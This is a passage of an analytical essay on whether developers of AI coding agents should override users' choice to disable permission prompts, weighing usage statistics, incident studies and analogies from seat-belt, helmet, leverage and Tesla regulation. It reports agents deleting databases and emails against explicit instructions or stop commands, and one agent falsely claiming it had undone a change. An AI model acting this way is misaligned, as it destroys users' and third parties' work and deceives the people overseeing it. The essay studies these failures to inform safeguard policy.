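Prompts take up $5 worth of her time per session, so if they prevent only $2.99 of loss, requiring them leaves her and her clients $2.01 worse off in total. Skipping them would also no longer be negligent under the Learned Hand test, because the earlier finding of negligence assumed that prompts always worked.

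To justify the $5, prompts would have to stop at least 23% of disasters. Anthropic's testers stopped a smaller share, even early in their sessions. Yan's participants were well above 23%, and at their rate prompts would prevent about $13 of loss per session. The case for compulsory prompts depends on which group the freelancer resembles, and a developer could find out by testing programmers on their own projects. Without that evidence, overriding her choice would be hard to defend, because the prompts may do almost nothing.

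Auto mode is a much better candidate. She would have reason to choose it without any pressure if the time she lost to delays and mistaken blocks were worth less than $1.78 per session, which is 89% of her own $2 expected loss. It would be worthwhile for her and her clients together as long as that time were worth less than $19.58.

Between those two figures, her interests conflict with her clients'. If mistaken blocks cost her $6 a session, declining auto mode would serve her own interests, but her clients would lose $17.80 a session in expected protection. A developer could then justify imposing auto mode only on the clients' behalf. To find out whether she is in that position, the developer would have to measure how often auto mode stops harmless commands in work like hers and how long she takes to get around each mistaken block.

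## What users choose in practice and what has gone wrong

Developers can see from their own records how users configure their agents. Anthropic published some of its figures for Claude Code in August 2026, a week before it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its main individual and team plans.

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
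| Proposed plans that users reject | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |
| Users who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who have written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% |

The freelancer's setting is therefore fairly common, and many users come close to it without choosing bypass mode. About 5% have a rule that lets the agent run any shell command. Another 43% have a rule that lets it run any program in a language such as Python, and Anthropic considers this essentially as broad. A user who wrote such a rule to stop permission prompts for one test script may not realise how much else it allows.

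Anthropic made the default safer without overriding any user's choice. Bypass mode remained available. Users who had already picked another default might be asked once whether they wanted to switch, and nothing changed for those who had pinned their choice.

Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users approve prompts by reflex, especially since users reject so many plans. An earlier Anthropic post put the rate at roughly 93%. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves about 99% of the actions that reach it, yet it caught 90.3% of the overreaching actions they invented to test it. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design,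 not because they think it is unsafe. The experiment in which Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention.

Other developers have published less. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI let Codex run every command that begins with the word "python", but they don't report how many people choose Full Access. Outside researchers have to rely on what users make public. UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) draws on 18,470 Claude Code settings files that programmers had put on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It concluded that one programmer in five had let agents take high-risk actions with no human oversight. UpGuard is a security company with an interest in alarming results, and people who publish their settings may be more careless than most.

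Some agents don't offer the choice. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode made them approve every action covered by a permission policy, and they found no way to turn this off. OpenAI therefore lets Codex users turn off all approval prompts but doesn't seem to let ChatGPT users do the same. A company might defend the difference by saying that programmers understand their tools better, but programmers' agents can usually do more damage.

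A user's settings don't always reflect the user's choices. *Run mode not respected*, a complaint on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, concerns a user who had chosen to let only listed commands run without a prompt. When the user approved a single command, a box that Cursor had ticked by default switched all their work to automated review. A reply from Cursor's side acknowledged that this wasn't "clear enough on consent". The new mode still checked risky commands, so the user lost little protection. But if Cursor had then counted this user as preferring automated review, it would have mistaken its own default for the user's choice.

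### Experienced users and their agents

Users give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions.

This is consistent with the experiments on rare events, but there are other explanations. Users may have learnt that the agent is good at their kind of work. Cautious people may have stopped using it early, leaving the bolder ones to reach 750 sessions. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to set it up as they wanted.

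Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic thinks these users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about danger, though some of the corrections may have been. Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

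The same study looked at about a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is right, an agent that stopped only before irreversible actions would interrupt its user about once every 125 actions, which might be rare enough that users would read the prompt. But users presumably want most of the irreversible actions, so they could still learn to approve them without looking, only more slowly.

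### Why users loosen control

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about approval prompts. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that an agent is meant to save time, but "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

These practitioners don't treat all requests alike. About 77% look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. 69% are less willing to permit deletion than other actions, and 23% would never permit it. 82% are more willing to approve requests when the agent works in an isolated environment. If they behave as they describe, many of them are less cautious where little can go wrong, and requiring approval prompts on a practice project would protect little. But these figures are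 self-reported, and fewer than one in six of Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command when one appeared.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, suggest one reason for the mismatch. They surveyed 203 programmers about how they review the code an agent writes and the actions it asks to take. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Programmers have long experience of finding mistakes in code, but a deleted database may leave no trace there, so even a conscientious code reviewer can miss it.

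The freedom these programmers gave their agents varied much more between programmers than between kinds of work. If they were adjusting their settings to the stakes, one would expect larger differences between kinds of work. Each programmer seems instead to have a habit and apply it to most tasks. A habit can reflect a real attitude to risk, as the proxy model assumes, but a programmer can also carry it over from a hobby project to a client's server without reconsidering it.

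Programmers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. People who use agents all day probably hear about more accidents and also click through more prompts, so this result is discouraging but doesn't test whether telling users about accidents makes them careful. Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of their 583 submissions, many of them rushed or duplicated, and the rest came from volunteers, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

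When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade programmers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 56% wanted finer control over what it could reach. So a programmer who turns off prompts may well welcome other limits. Programmers are less likely to resist a developer that blocks one destructive action, or makes it reversible, than one that brings all the prompts back.

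Outside programming, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults to imagine an AI agent doing everyday tasks, such as booking travel or managing money. Each person judged nine tasks. Participants wanted the agent to do the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to hand over communication, choosing complete automation in 25% of answers, and least willing to hand over mental health tasks, choosing it in 10%.

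Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people would automate. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about 0.47 of a point more automation. Respondents also rated how much each activity affected the well-being of people they cared about, but these ratings had no detectable association with how much they would automate (−0.02, with a standard error of 0.02). A developer therefore can't assume that a user who chooses a high-risk setting has considered the risk to others.

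The analysis held trust constant, so if people trust an agent less with tasks that affect their families, the effect of their concern would show up as an effect of trust. The question was also about loved ones, not clients or strangers, whom most people would presumably worry about less.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Yet only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Many people may take their right to intervene for granted or may not have thought about it. Either way, the study is weak evidence that the public wants compulsory approval.

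### Harm in manual and automatic sessions

Anthropic has also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7 for severity, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

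Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had a lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Auto mode loses its advantage if the system flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and its advantage is larger than it looks if the system flags them less often than manual ones. Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed to compare the two flag rates.

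The two groups may also differ because users chose their own modes. Someone who works on a live database may keep manual approval because mistakes there can do serious damage. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the prompts helped. Beginners may have stayed with manual approval because it was the default. But people in auto mode tend to give the agent longer jobs, with more chances for something to go wrong, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic could have learned more from its August change of default by first switching a random half of accounts and comparing the two halves.

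The comparison also leaves out bypass mode, which an override would take away. Like the testers' results, it suggests that manual approval doesn't protect people very well, but it can't show how much harm the freelancer would avoid by leaving bypass mode.

Gusto, an Anthropic customer, gives a rough idea of how often auto mode would block an action in her sessions. Its engineers had been drifting towards bypassing permission checks because they were tired of prompts. Since mid-May, about 10% of sessions there have included at least one blocked action. At that rate, she would meet a block in 200 of her 2,000 sessions a year. Auto mode is worth choosing for her own sake if it costs her less than $1.78 a session on average, so each session with a block could take up to about $18 worth of her time, or 18 minutes if her time is worth $60 an hour.

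She would probably need less than that, since Trębacz and colleagues report that after a refusal, Codex finds an acceptable alternative without help more than half the time. Gusto is only one company, and Anthropic chose it as an example. Still, judging by the figures, many people in the freelancer's position would probably gain from auto mode even if they cared only about their own losses. If so, a developer should be able to persuade many of them to use it without forcing anyone.

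### What reports of damage contain

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for running an agent without approval prompts. The reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of a possible attack and 83 flaws that nobody had shown to cause damage. The analysis excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

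They studied the consequences in the 207 incidents and demonstrations:

- In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, the user's other files, or secrets such as passwords.
- Where they could tell whether the victim could recover, 40% of the losses were permanent, in whole or in part. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo.
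- Where they knew how the agent had responded, it carried on in 68% of cases as if nothing had gone wrong. In 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

The first finding matters for consent because a user who lets an agent work freely on a project may think she can lose only that project. In more than two-fifths of these cases, she could have lost more.

Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. Comparing this with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode can't show how much riskier the mode is, because the two figures cover different products and periods, and bypass mode may have been rarer in 2024 and 2025. The 80 reports may also include users who allowed everything by some other route. Some reports describe flaws that researchers found, not sessions that went wrong. Nobody can calculate a rate of disaster from these reports, because nobody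 knows how many sessions there were in total.

The reports give a rough limit on what compulsory prompts could achieve. Zhong and colleagues didn't count automatic approval among the causes in the other 210 reports, so forbidding it would probably have changed little in those cases. In the 80 cases where they did, prompts would have stopped about 11 of the dangerous actions if users had caught them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, or about 48 at the rate of Yan's participants. Prompts themselves contributed to the incidents in 31 reports because they displayed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

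Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, found a similar pattern in users' complaints to the makers of coding tools. Of 16,586 complaints, they confirmed 547 as genuine safety failures and rated 326 of those as high or critical in severity. Data loss occurred in 170 of the failures. Over 65% of the failures happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems, which are ordinary jobs that few users would consider dangerous. Both studies draw heavily on complaints posted on GitHub, so some incidents may appear in both. People also rarely complain about trivial mistakes, which makes the average failure look worse than it is.

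A larger collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), has 487 records and separates harm that happened from harm that researchers only showed to be possible. The distinction matters when a developer uses such records to justify an override, because a demonstrated weakness is a good reason to repair the product but provides little evidence of how often users' choices end badly.

Zhong and colleagues propose making agents' changes reversible instead of asking the user to approve them beforehand. Their system, YoloFS, holds back every change to the user's files until she accepts it, and saves the state of the files after each command so the agent can restore an earlier version. It still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, since nobody can undo a leak. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still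 reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS (99%) and needed less input from the user.

This safeguard, like an automatic backup, would be easier to impose than prompts, but it covers only files on the user's own machine. It would not help with an email an agent had already sent or a database another company hosts.

### Users who had asked for caution

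In April 2026 a company founder said that his Cursor agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, had deleted his company's production database. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, recounts that the agent deleted the database and all its backups with a single request to a cloud provider. The news headline he links to reports that this took nine seconds, which is far too short for anyone to interrupt. It also reports that the agent afterwards confessed to violating every principle it was given, so the founder had apparently set rules for it.

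The company bore the loss, and its customers presumably did too if their records were in the database. The founder's case is close to the freelancer's, and it shows that a rule allowing bypass mode on a production database only with a recent backup should also require the backup to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

Blocking the deletion of the database would have prevented the loss without overriding any choice the founder is known to have made. The cloud provider was better placed to do this than Cursor or Anthropic, because it receives every request to delete its databases, whichever agent or person sends it. It could also keep backups for a few days after a deletion, with little downside for users who meant to delete their data.

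In a similar case in July 2025, an agent on the programming service Replit reportedly deleted a live database. According to *The Agent Incident Registry*, the user had repeatedly told it not to make changes, and a code freeze (a period when nobody may alter the software) was in force. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a less destructive case from September 2025. A programmer told Claude to add new code to a live system without changing anything already there. Claude changed a settings file anyway, then reported that it had undone the change when it hadn't. A separate fault in its new code crashed the system, which also harmed anyone relying on it.

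In February 2026, OpenClaw, an agent that people run for themselves, began deleting emails in bulk from the account of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, and continued after she explicitly told it to stop. According to the report that Lambert links to, it deleted 200 emails. The loss was mainly hers, so on Mill's view she was entitled to run the risk, but she tried to withdraw her consent and failed. Her case supports having a stop command that works even if the model ignores it. Switching off prompts does not mean that a user has declined such a command.

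In these cases, the users had asked for more caution than they got. Some may also have turned off prompts, but enforcing their explicit instructions still wouldn't have overridden their choices. The best-known disasters are therefore stronger evidence for making agents follow instructions than for overriding users.

Lambert argues that software outside the model should enforce such rules. He built his own assistant so that any tool not marked as read-only waits for him to confirm, and each confirmation expires after ten minutes. He believes this would have stopped both the April deletion and the loss of Yue's emails. It would certainly have held up the agent until someone responded. But each request in his app covers at most six identical actions, so 200 deletions would have produced 34 requests, and the experiments on prompts give little reason to expect a busy person to read them all. Lambert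 also accepts that his own assistant can't change anything while he is away, but a developer that imposed this limit on everyone would be abolishing bypass mode.

### Users who had not

One report that Zhong and colleagues collected fits the definition of an override much better. A Cursor user turned off the tool's protection against deletions so the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

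The user had explicitly declined the safeguard. Keeping it on would probably have saved the project, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing a sensible job. The user wanted to let the agent delete duplicate files, but turning off the safeguard let it delete anything, and the safeguard stayed off after the job was done. A permission that covered only the duplicates, or that expired when the task ended, would have given the user everything they wanted. The case therefore supports restoring the safeguard after the task, but gives little support for refusing to turn it off. If only the user's own work was at risk, a soft paternalist would ask whether the user knew that the safeguard would stay off.

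Some losses come from risks the user never considered. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a programmer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and duplicated services the programmer already had. Six months later the bill was $2,400, for something that should have cost about $30. The programmer had not declined a spending limit, so a default limit would not have overridden their choice. A prompt showing the monthly price would probably have been enough, since people understand $375 a month much more easily than a shell command.

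In other cases the loss would have fallen on colleagues. Anthropic, whose staff use auto mode by default, describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a shared computing system. Claude had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. An employee who had switched to bypass mode would have exposed all of that work to the agent's mistake. An employer can forbid bypass mode on its own system, but a developer selling to outside customers usually can't tell whether a system is shared, which is another reason to let organisations lock their own settings.

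Agents can also hurt people without deleting anything. One agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer, and Meta's agent Muse disclosed a user's home address. A rule against destructive commands would not have prevented either incident. To prevent them, an agent would have to stop before publishing or sending anything about an identifiable person, which would interrupt a lot of harmless correspondence.

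The two cases differ in who was harmed. Muse exposed its own user, so it matters what she had agreed to share and with whom. Even if she had allowed the agent to give out her address, say for deliveries, she may still not have agreed to this disclosure, and a confirmation request would have let her decide. In the other case, the attack harmed Shambaugh, and he could not have consented to it through settings someone else chose for the agent. A confirmation request would have protected him only if the person running the agent had read the text and objected to it. If that person had wanted the attack published, only a limit they couldn't lift would have helped him.

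## Safety features imposed on unwilling users of other products

Anthropic left bypass mode available when it changed its default, so its records can't show how users would react to losing it. Drivers, motorcyclists and traders have lost similar options, and regulators and researchers recorded some of what happened next.

| Limit | Who imposed it | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that wouldn't start until people in the front seats buckled up (US, 1974 models) | The federal road safety regulator | The occupants' own safety |
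| Compulsory motorcycle helmets (US states) | State legislatures | Riders' own safety, and the cost of treating them |
| Caps on borrowing in a type of financial bet (EU, 2018) | The EU's markets regulator | Clients' misjudgement of a complex product |
| Removal of a setting that let cars roll through stop signs (US, 2022) | Tesla, after meetings with the road safety regulator | Danger to other road users |

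Only Tesla was in the position of an agent's developer, changing a product it had already supplied.

### Cars that would not start

By the early 1970s, new American cars had seat belts, but few people wore them. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, first tried a light and a buzzer that ran for at least a minute. Drivers got around them by fastening the belt and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it stayed pulled out. From August 1973, NHTSA therefore required an ignition interlock, which let the engine start only if the driver sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt.

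Until car makers could fit air bags or other automatic protection, NHTSA wanted the seat belt interlock to protect people from their own choice not to buckle up. Its main purpose can't have been to stop unbelted people from hurting others in the car. That danger comes from rear passengers, whom a crash throws into the seats in front, and the interlock checked only the front seats.

A 1975 study recorded belt use at 138 sites in six parts of the country:

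| Cars observed | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1972 models with no reminder | 23% |
| 1972 models with a light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973 models with a light and buzzer | 28% |
| 1974 models with an interlock | 59% |

NHTSA's survey of 19 cities found an even larger rise in belt use, from 28% to 67%. No reminder had produced a comparable increase. Still, about two-fifths of drivers with an interlock were not wearing a belt in the 1975 study. Belt use in these cars then fell as more owners disconnected or bypassed the device. According to Automotive Fleet, a later NHTSA survey found belt use of about 20% across all the cars it covered, down from 25% three years earlier.

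NHTSA could have foreseen this. In the only trial it is known to have funded before the rule, which used rental cars, a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. Buzzers raised belt use in that trial from 23% to about 50%, but a study of privately owned cars had found no significant effect. People seldom tamper with a car they have rented for a few days. A developer that tries a compulsory safeguard on paid testers could be misled in the same way, because testers have little reason to spend time getting around it.

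The interlock also stopped people from idling the engine or moving the car slowly without a belt, when they were in little danger. After many complaints, Congress ended the requirement in 1974, a year after it began. The Transportation Research Board recounts that Congress also barred NHTSA from requiring any interlock, or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. NHTSA instead required a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a test on rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with the chime wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% without it.

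This ban remained in force after the anger that caused it had faded. When a petitioner asked for better reminders in 1998, NHTSA replied that it had no authority to require a longer sound. Because the regulator had demanded too much in 1973, it still could not require something milder 25 years later.

Drivers accepted some compulsion. Observed belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992 as 42 states made wearing belts compulsory, though belts had also become more comfortable. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports a later study in which about 80% of participants found a gearshift interlock acceptable, but only 32% favoured an ignition interlock. A gearshift interlock lets the engine run and intervenes when the car is about to move. The equivalent for an agent is a check just before a destructive command, with no prompts during the harmless work before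 it.

### Motorcycle helmets in Michigan

Until 1975, the US government could withhold highway money from states that didn't require every motorcyclist to wear a helmet. Congress then removed that power, and many states weakened or repealed their helmet laws. In April 2012, Michigan began allowing riders aged 21 or over to go without a helmet if they had a valid motorcycle licence and $20,000 of extra insurance.

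*The Impact of Michigan's Partial Repeal of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law* (Carter, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) compared the year before the change with the year after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Riders in crashes who wore a helmet | 93.7% | 71.1% |
| Riders in crashes who died | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Injured riders at trauma centres who had a head injury | 43.4% | 49.6% |
| Injured riders at trauma centres who had a neurosurgical procedure | 3.7% | 6.5% |

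While the old law was in force, nearly all riders in crashes wore helmets, probably because police can easily see when a rider isn't wearing one.

The unchanged death rate is weaker evidence for repeal than it looks. Over the two years, 5.4% of riders without helmets died, compared with 2.8% of riders with them. If helmets explain most of that gap, the fall in helmet use should have raised the overall death rate by about half a percentage point. With roughly 3,600 riders a year in the study, that is about 20 deaths on top of about 120, and chance could easily hide a rise of that size in a single year. The death rate among helmeted riders also fell from 3.2% to 2.2%, possibly because the most reckless riders stopped wearing helmets, and this offset the harm.

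Longer records suggest that deaths increased after the repeal. Michigan Auto Law's *Michigan Helmet Law Repeal*, a law firm's page, gives 109 deaths in 3,178 motorcycle crashes in 2011 and 122 deaths in 2,723 crashes in 2019. Deaths per 100 crashes rose from 3.4 to 4.5, though much else may have changed in eight years. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Since Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal, Deaths Up, Injuries Down* takes the fall in injuries as a sign that the worst fears of the repeal's opponents had not come true. But injuries could have fallen because there were fewer crashes, even if each crash had become more dangerous.

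Defenders of helmet laws often answer the charge of paternalism by pointing to the medical bills that other people pay. The evidence for such costs is fairly good. Carter and colleagues cite an analysis in which medical insurance claims by Michigan motorcyclists grew 22% larger relative to those in neighbouring states. RideApart's *Again, Repealing Motorcycle Helmet Laws Is Incredibly Stupid Because People Die* covers a study in the *Journal of the American College of Surgeons* which found that repeal raised the average hospital cost per crash patient by 26%. However, 78% of the patients in Carter and colleagues' sample had private health insurance, so taxpayers didn't pay most of the bills, though private insurers recover much of what they pay out through their other customers' premiums.

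A state can also charge riders for these costs, as Michigan roughly does with its insurance condition. The required insurance covers only the first $20,000, so somebody else must pay the rest of a larger bill. Similarly, the freelancer who has $30,000 to her name could destroy $200,000 worth of her clients' data and be unable to pay for most of the loss.

Harm to others, including hospital costs, is a much better reason to require precautions that take little from users than ones that take a lot. Critics can object that the argument from medical bills seems to support banning motorcycles even more strongly than requiring helmets, since people on motorcycles are 27 times as likely to die in a crash as people in cars. But a ban would take away something riders care about deeply, while a helmet takes away rather little. For an agent, the same reasoning would support a compulsory backup before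 it supported removing bypass mode.

Michigan's exemption also affected people it didn't cover. Riders under 21 still had to wear helmets, but helmet use among 16- to 20-year-olds in crashes fell from 88.8% to 72.7%. Among riders over the alcohol limit, it fell from 83.8% to 44.7%. By Feinberg's standard, a drunk rider's choice is among the least voluntary, so the repeal reduced protection for the riders a soft paternalist would most want to protect. If a developer reserved bypass mode for experienced users, beginners might copy those users' settings.

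### Caps on leverage

A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet on the price of a currency, share or other asset that the client doesn't own. Brokers let clients place bets much larger than their deposits, and the ratio of bet to deposit is called leverage. At 100:1, a client who deposits €1,000 controls a position of €100,000, and a 1% fall in the price wipes out her deposit. At 30:1, the same fall costs her €300.

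The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, announced limits on contracts for difference (CFDs) in March 2018 and brought them into force that August. National regulators had found that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money, with average losses per client ranging from €1,600 to €29,000. ESMA objected to the complexity of CFDs, their excessive leverage and the way brokers marketed them. When it later renewed the limits, it described leverage caps ranging from 30:1 down to 2:1, depending on how volatile the asset is.

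These grounds are close to soft paternalism. People who open a trading account presumably expect to make money, and roughly three-quarters or more of these accounts didn't, which suggests that many of their holders were mistaken. The loss rate alone wouldn't show this, since most lottery players also lose and know that they will. No developer has comparable evidence about bypass mode, and the freelancer gains from it on average if only her own money counts.

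The caps apply only to retail clients. Under EU law, a client can ask her broker to treat her as a professional if she meets two of three tests: frequent large trades, a portfolio of more than €500,000, and at least a year in a relevant financial job. She then gives up the caps' protection. This lets informed people choose their own level of risk, though a broker that profits from bigger trades has a motive to approve requests too easily.

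An expert exemption would suit agents less well. A wealthy, experienced trader probably understands her own losses and can bear them. But the freelancer might pass any test of skill, and her clients would still lose $200,000 if her agent destroyed their records. Experts may have fewer accidents, but they often work on more valuable systems.

It isn't clear how much money the caps saved. LeapRate's trade-press article *ESMA admits* reports ESMA's finding that a smaller share of retail accounts made a profit in August 2018, the first month of the caps, than in August 2017. This is weak evidence, because it compares single months and markets differ from year to year. The share of profitable accounts is also a poor measure of this policy. If a cap reduces a client's loss from €1,000 to €300, the account still counts as a losing one. A developer that imposes a safeguard on its users should likewise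 measure how much they lose as well as how many have accidents.

The burden fell on traders who understood the product. They now had to deposit at least €3,333 instead of €1,000 to take a €100,000 position.

Traders could try to avoid the caps by opening an account with a broker outside the EU, though it is unclear how many did. Brokers could also sell the same bet under another name. Britain's limits also covered what its regulator called "CFD-like options", according to an ESMA opinion on the British measures. A year after the caps began, a growing number of national regulators were proposing permanent limits of their own, according to Finance Magnates, another trade outlet.

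### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and step in when needed. In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" to the version it was testing with customers. A car could cross a junction with stop signs on every road at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping, as long as it detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that drivers had to opt in by choosing a profile called "Assertive" and that the feature appeared to break state laws.

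NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) records that Tesla met with the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022, decided on 20 January to disable this setting, and planned to start sending out the update in early February. The recall covered up to 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crash or injury that the setting had caused, so the recall was a precaution, mainly to protect other road users. Later versions of the software also left the setting out, and a driver could presumably keep it only by refusing updates.

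The recall delayed drivers by a few seconds at empty junctions. A blog post, *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, calls it "a very bad new power" for the regulator. One reader comments that countries which let drivers roll through clear junctions have better safety records than the United States. That may be true, but drivers in those countries expect one another to roll. Software that rolls through stops in thousands of cars changes the risk for people who expect a full stop and had no say in the decision.

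NHTSA has so far been more lenient about a much bolder setting. In October 2025, Tesla brought back a profile called "Mad Max", which has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the next boldest profile, "Hurry", according to release notes quoted by Electrek. Some drivers reported that it could exceed posted speed limits. *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla for more information but said that the driver was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws.

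NHTSA had already opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles and 58 reports, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla about red lights, railway crossings, wrong-way driving and misuse of lanes. For each incident, it requested the software version, the mileage and the time of the first alert, but not the driver's chosen profile. The answers therefore may not show whether bolder profiles lead to more violations. Anyone who investigates an agent's accidents should record the user's risk setting from the start.

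A car speeding through traffic is surely more dangerous than one rolling slowly across an empty junction, so the regulator's actions don't seem to match the size of the risk. The rolling stop was easier to act against because Tesla had deliberately programmed a specific illegal manoeuvre. When a profile only makes the car drive faster, people can more easily dispute who broke the law.

Tesla's driving profiles also limited drivers who wanted less risk. Until version 14 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver could set how far above the speed limit the car might go. Tesla replaced this setting with five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' got me a speeding ticket* describes a drive in the middle profile, "Standard", during which the car reached 78 kilometres per hour in a 50 zone. The writer, who was driving, would have capped the speed at about 65 under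 the old system. He accepts responsibility for the ticket but wants the control back, and he now uses FSD less on ordinary roads. In cases like his, a developer can reduce risk by offering finer choices.

European drivers apparently have those choices. InsideEVs' *Tesla's FSD Is Finally Approved In Europe. Only Not Everywhere Yet* cites reports from people who rode in the cars that the European version has a maximum speed and an adjustable offset instead of the profiles. European regulators also test such systems before drivers get them, whereas American drivers had the rolling stop for 15 months before it was withdrawn. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that the Dutch vehicle authority spent more than 18 months on its assessment and now requires monthly reports from Tesla.

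### How far the comparison carries over to agents

Seat belts cut the risk of death in a car crash by about 45% for people in the front seats, and helmets prevent lifelong brain injuries. An agent that wipes a database usually destroys work and money, and a good backup can restore much of the work. The case for protecting users from themselves is therefore weaker for most agents than for cars and motorcycles, where it was already disputed. With agents, harm to others is a larger share of the total harm. An unbelted driver mostly endangers himself, while ten-elevenths of the freelancer's expected losses fall on her clients.

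That makes "Mad Max" the closest of these cases to bypass mode, since one person picks the setting and strangers share the danger. But NHTSA's position that the driver is fully responsible fits agents badly. A Tesla driver is supposed to be watching and can brake, whereas a user usually turns on bypass mode to stop watching, and an agent can delete a database in nine seconds. A developer can hold the user responsible for choosing the mode but can't rely on her to prevent an accident.

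Permission prompts share the interlock's weakness of holding up ordinary, harmless use until the user does something. The interlock did this about once a trip, while an agent may do it every few seconds. Programmers can also avoid the prompts without cutting any wires, and many Claude Code users already have rules that let the agent run almost any program without a prompt. If Anthropic removed bypass mode but kept those rules, many users would hardly notice. If it removed both, it would anger many more people than the quarter of sessions that start in bypass mode would suggest.

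Software changes much faster than cars did in the 1970s. NHTSA couldn't redesign the seat-belt interlock in cars people had already bought, but a developer can introduce a limit, see that it blocks too much and withdraw it the next day. This speed makes a developer's mistakes easier to correct, but it also leaves users little time to object. Drivers who hated the interlock could write to Congress, and owners of older cars were unaffected, whereas a developer can change every copy of an agent overnight.

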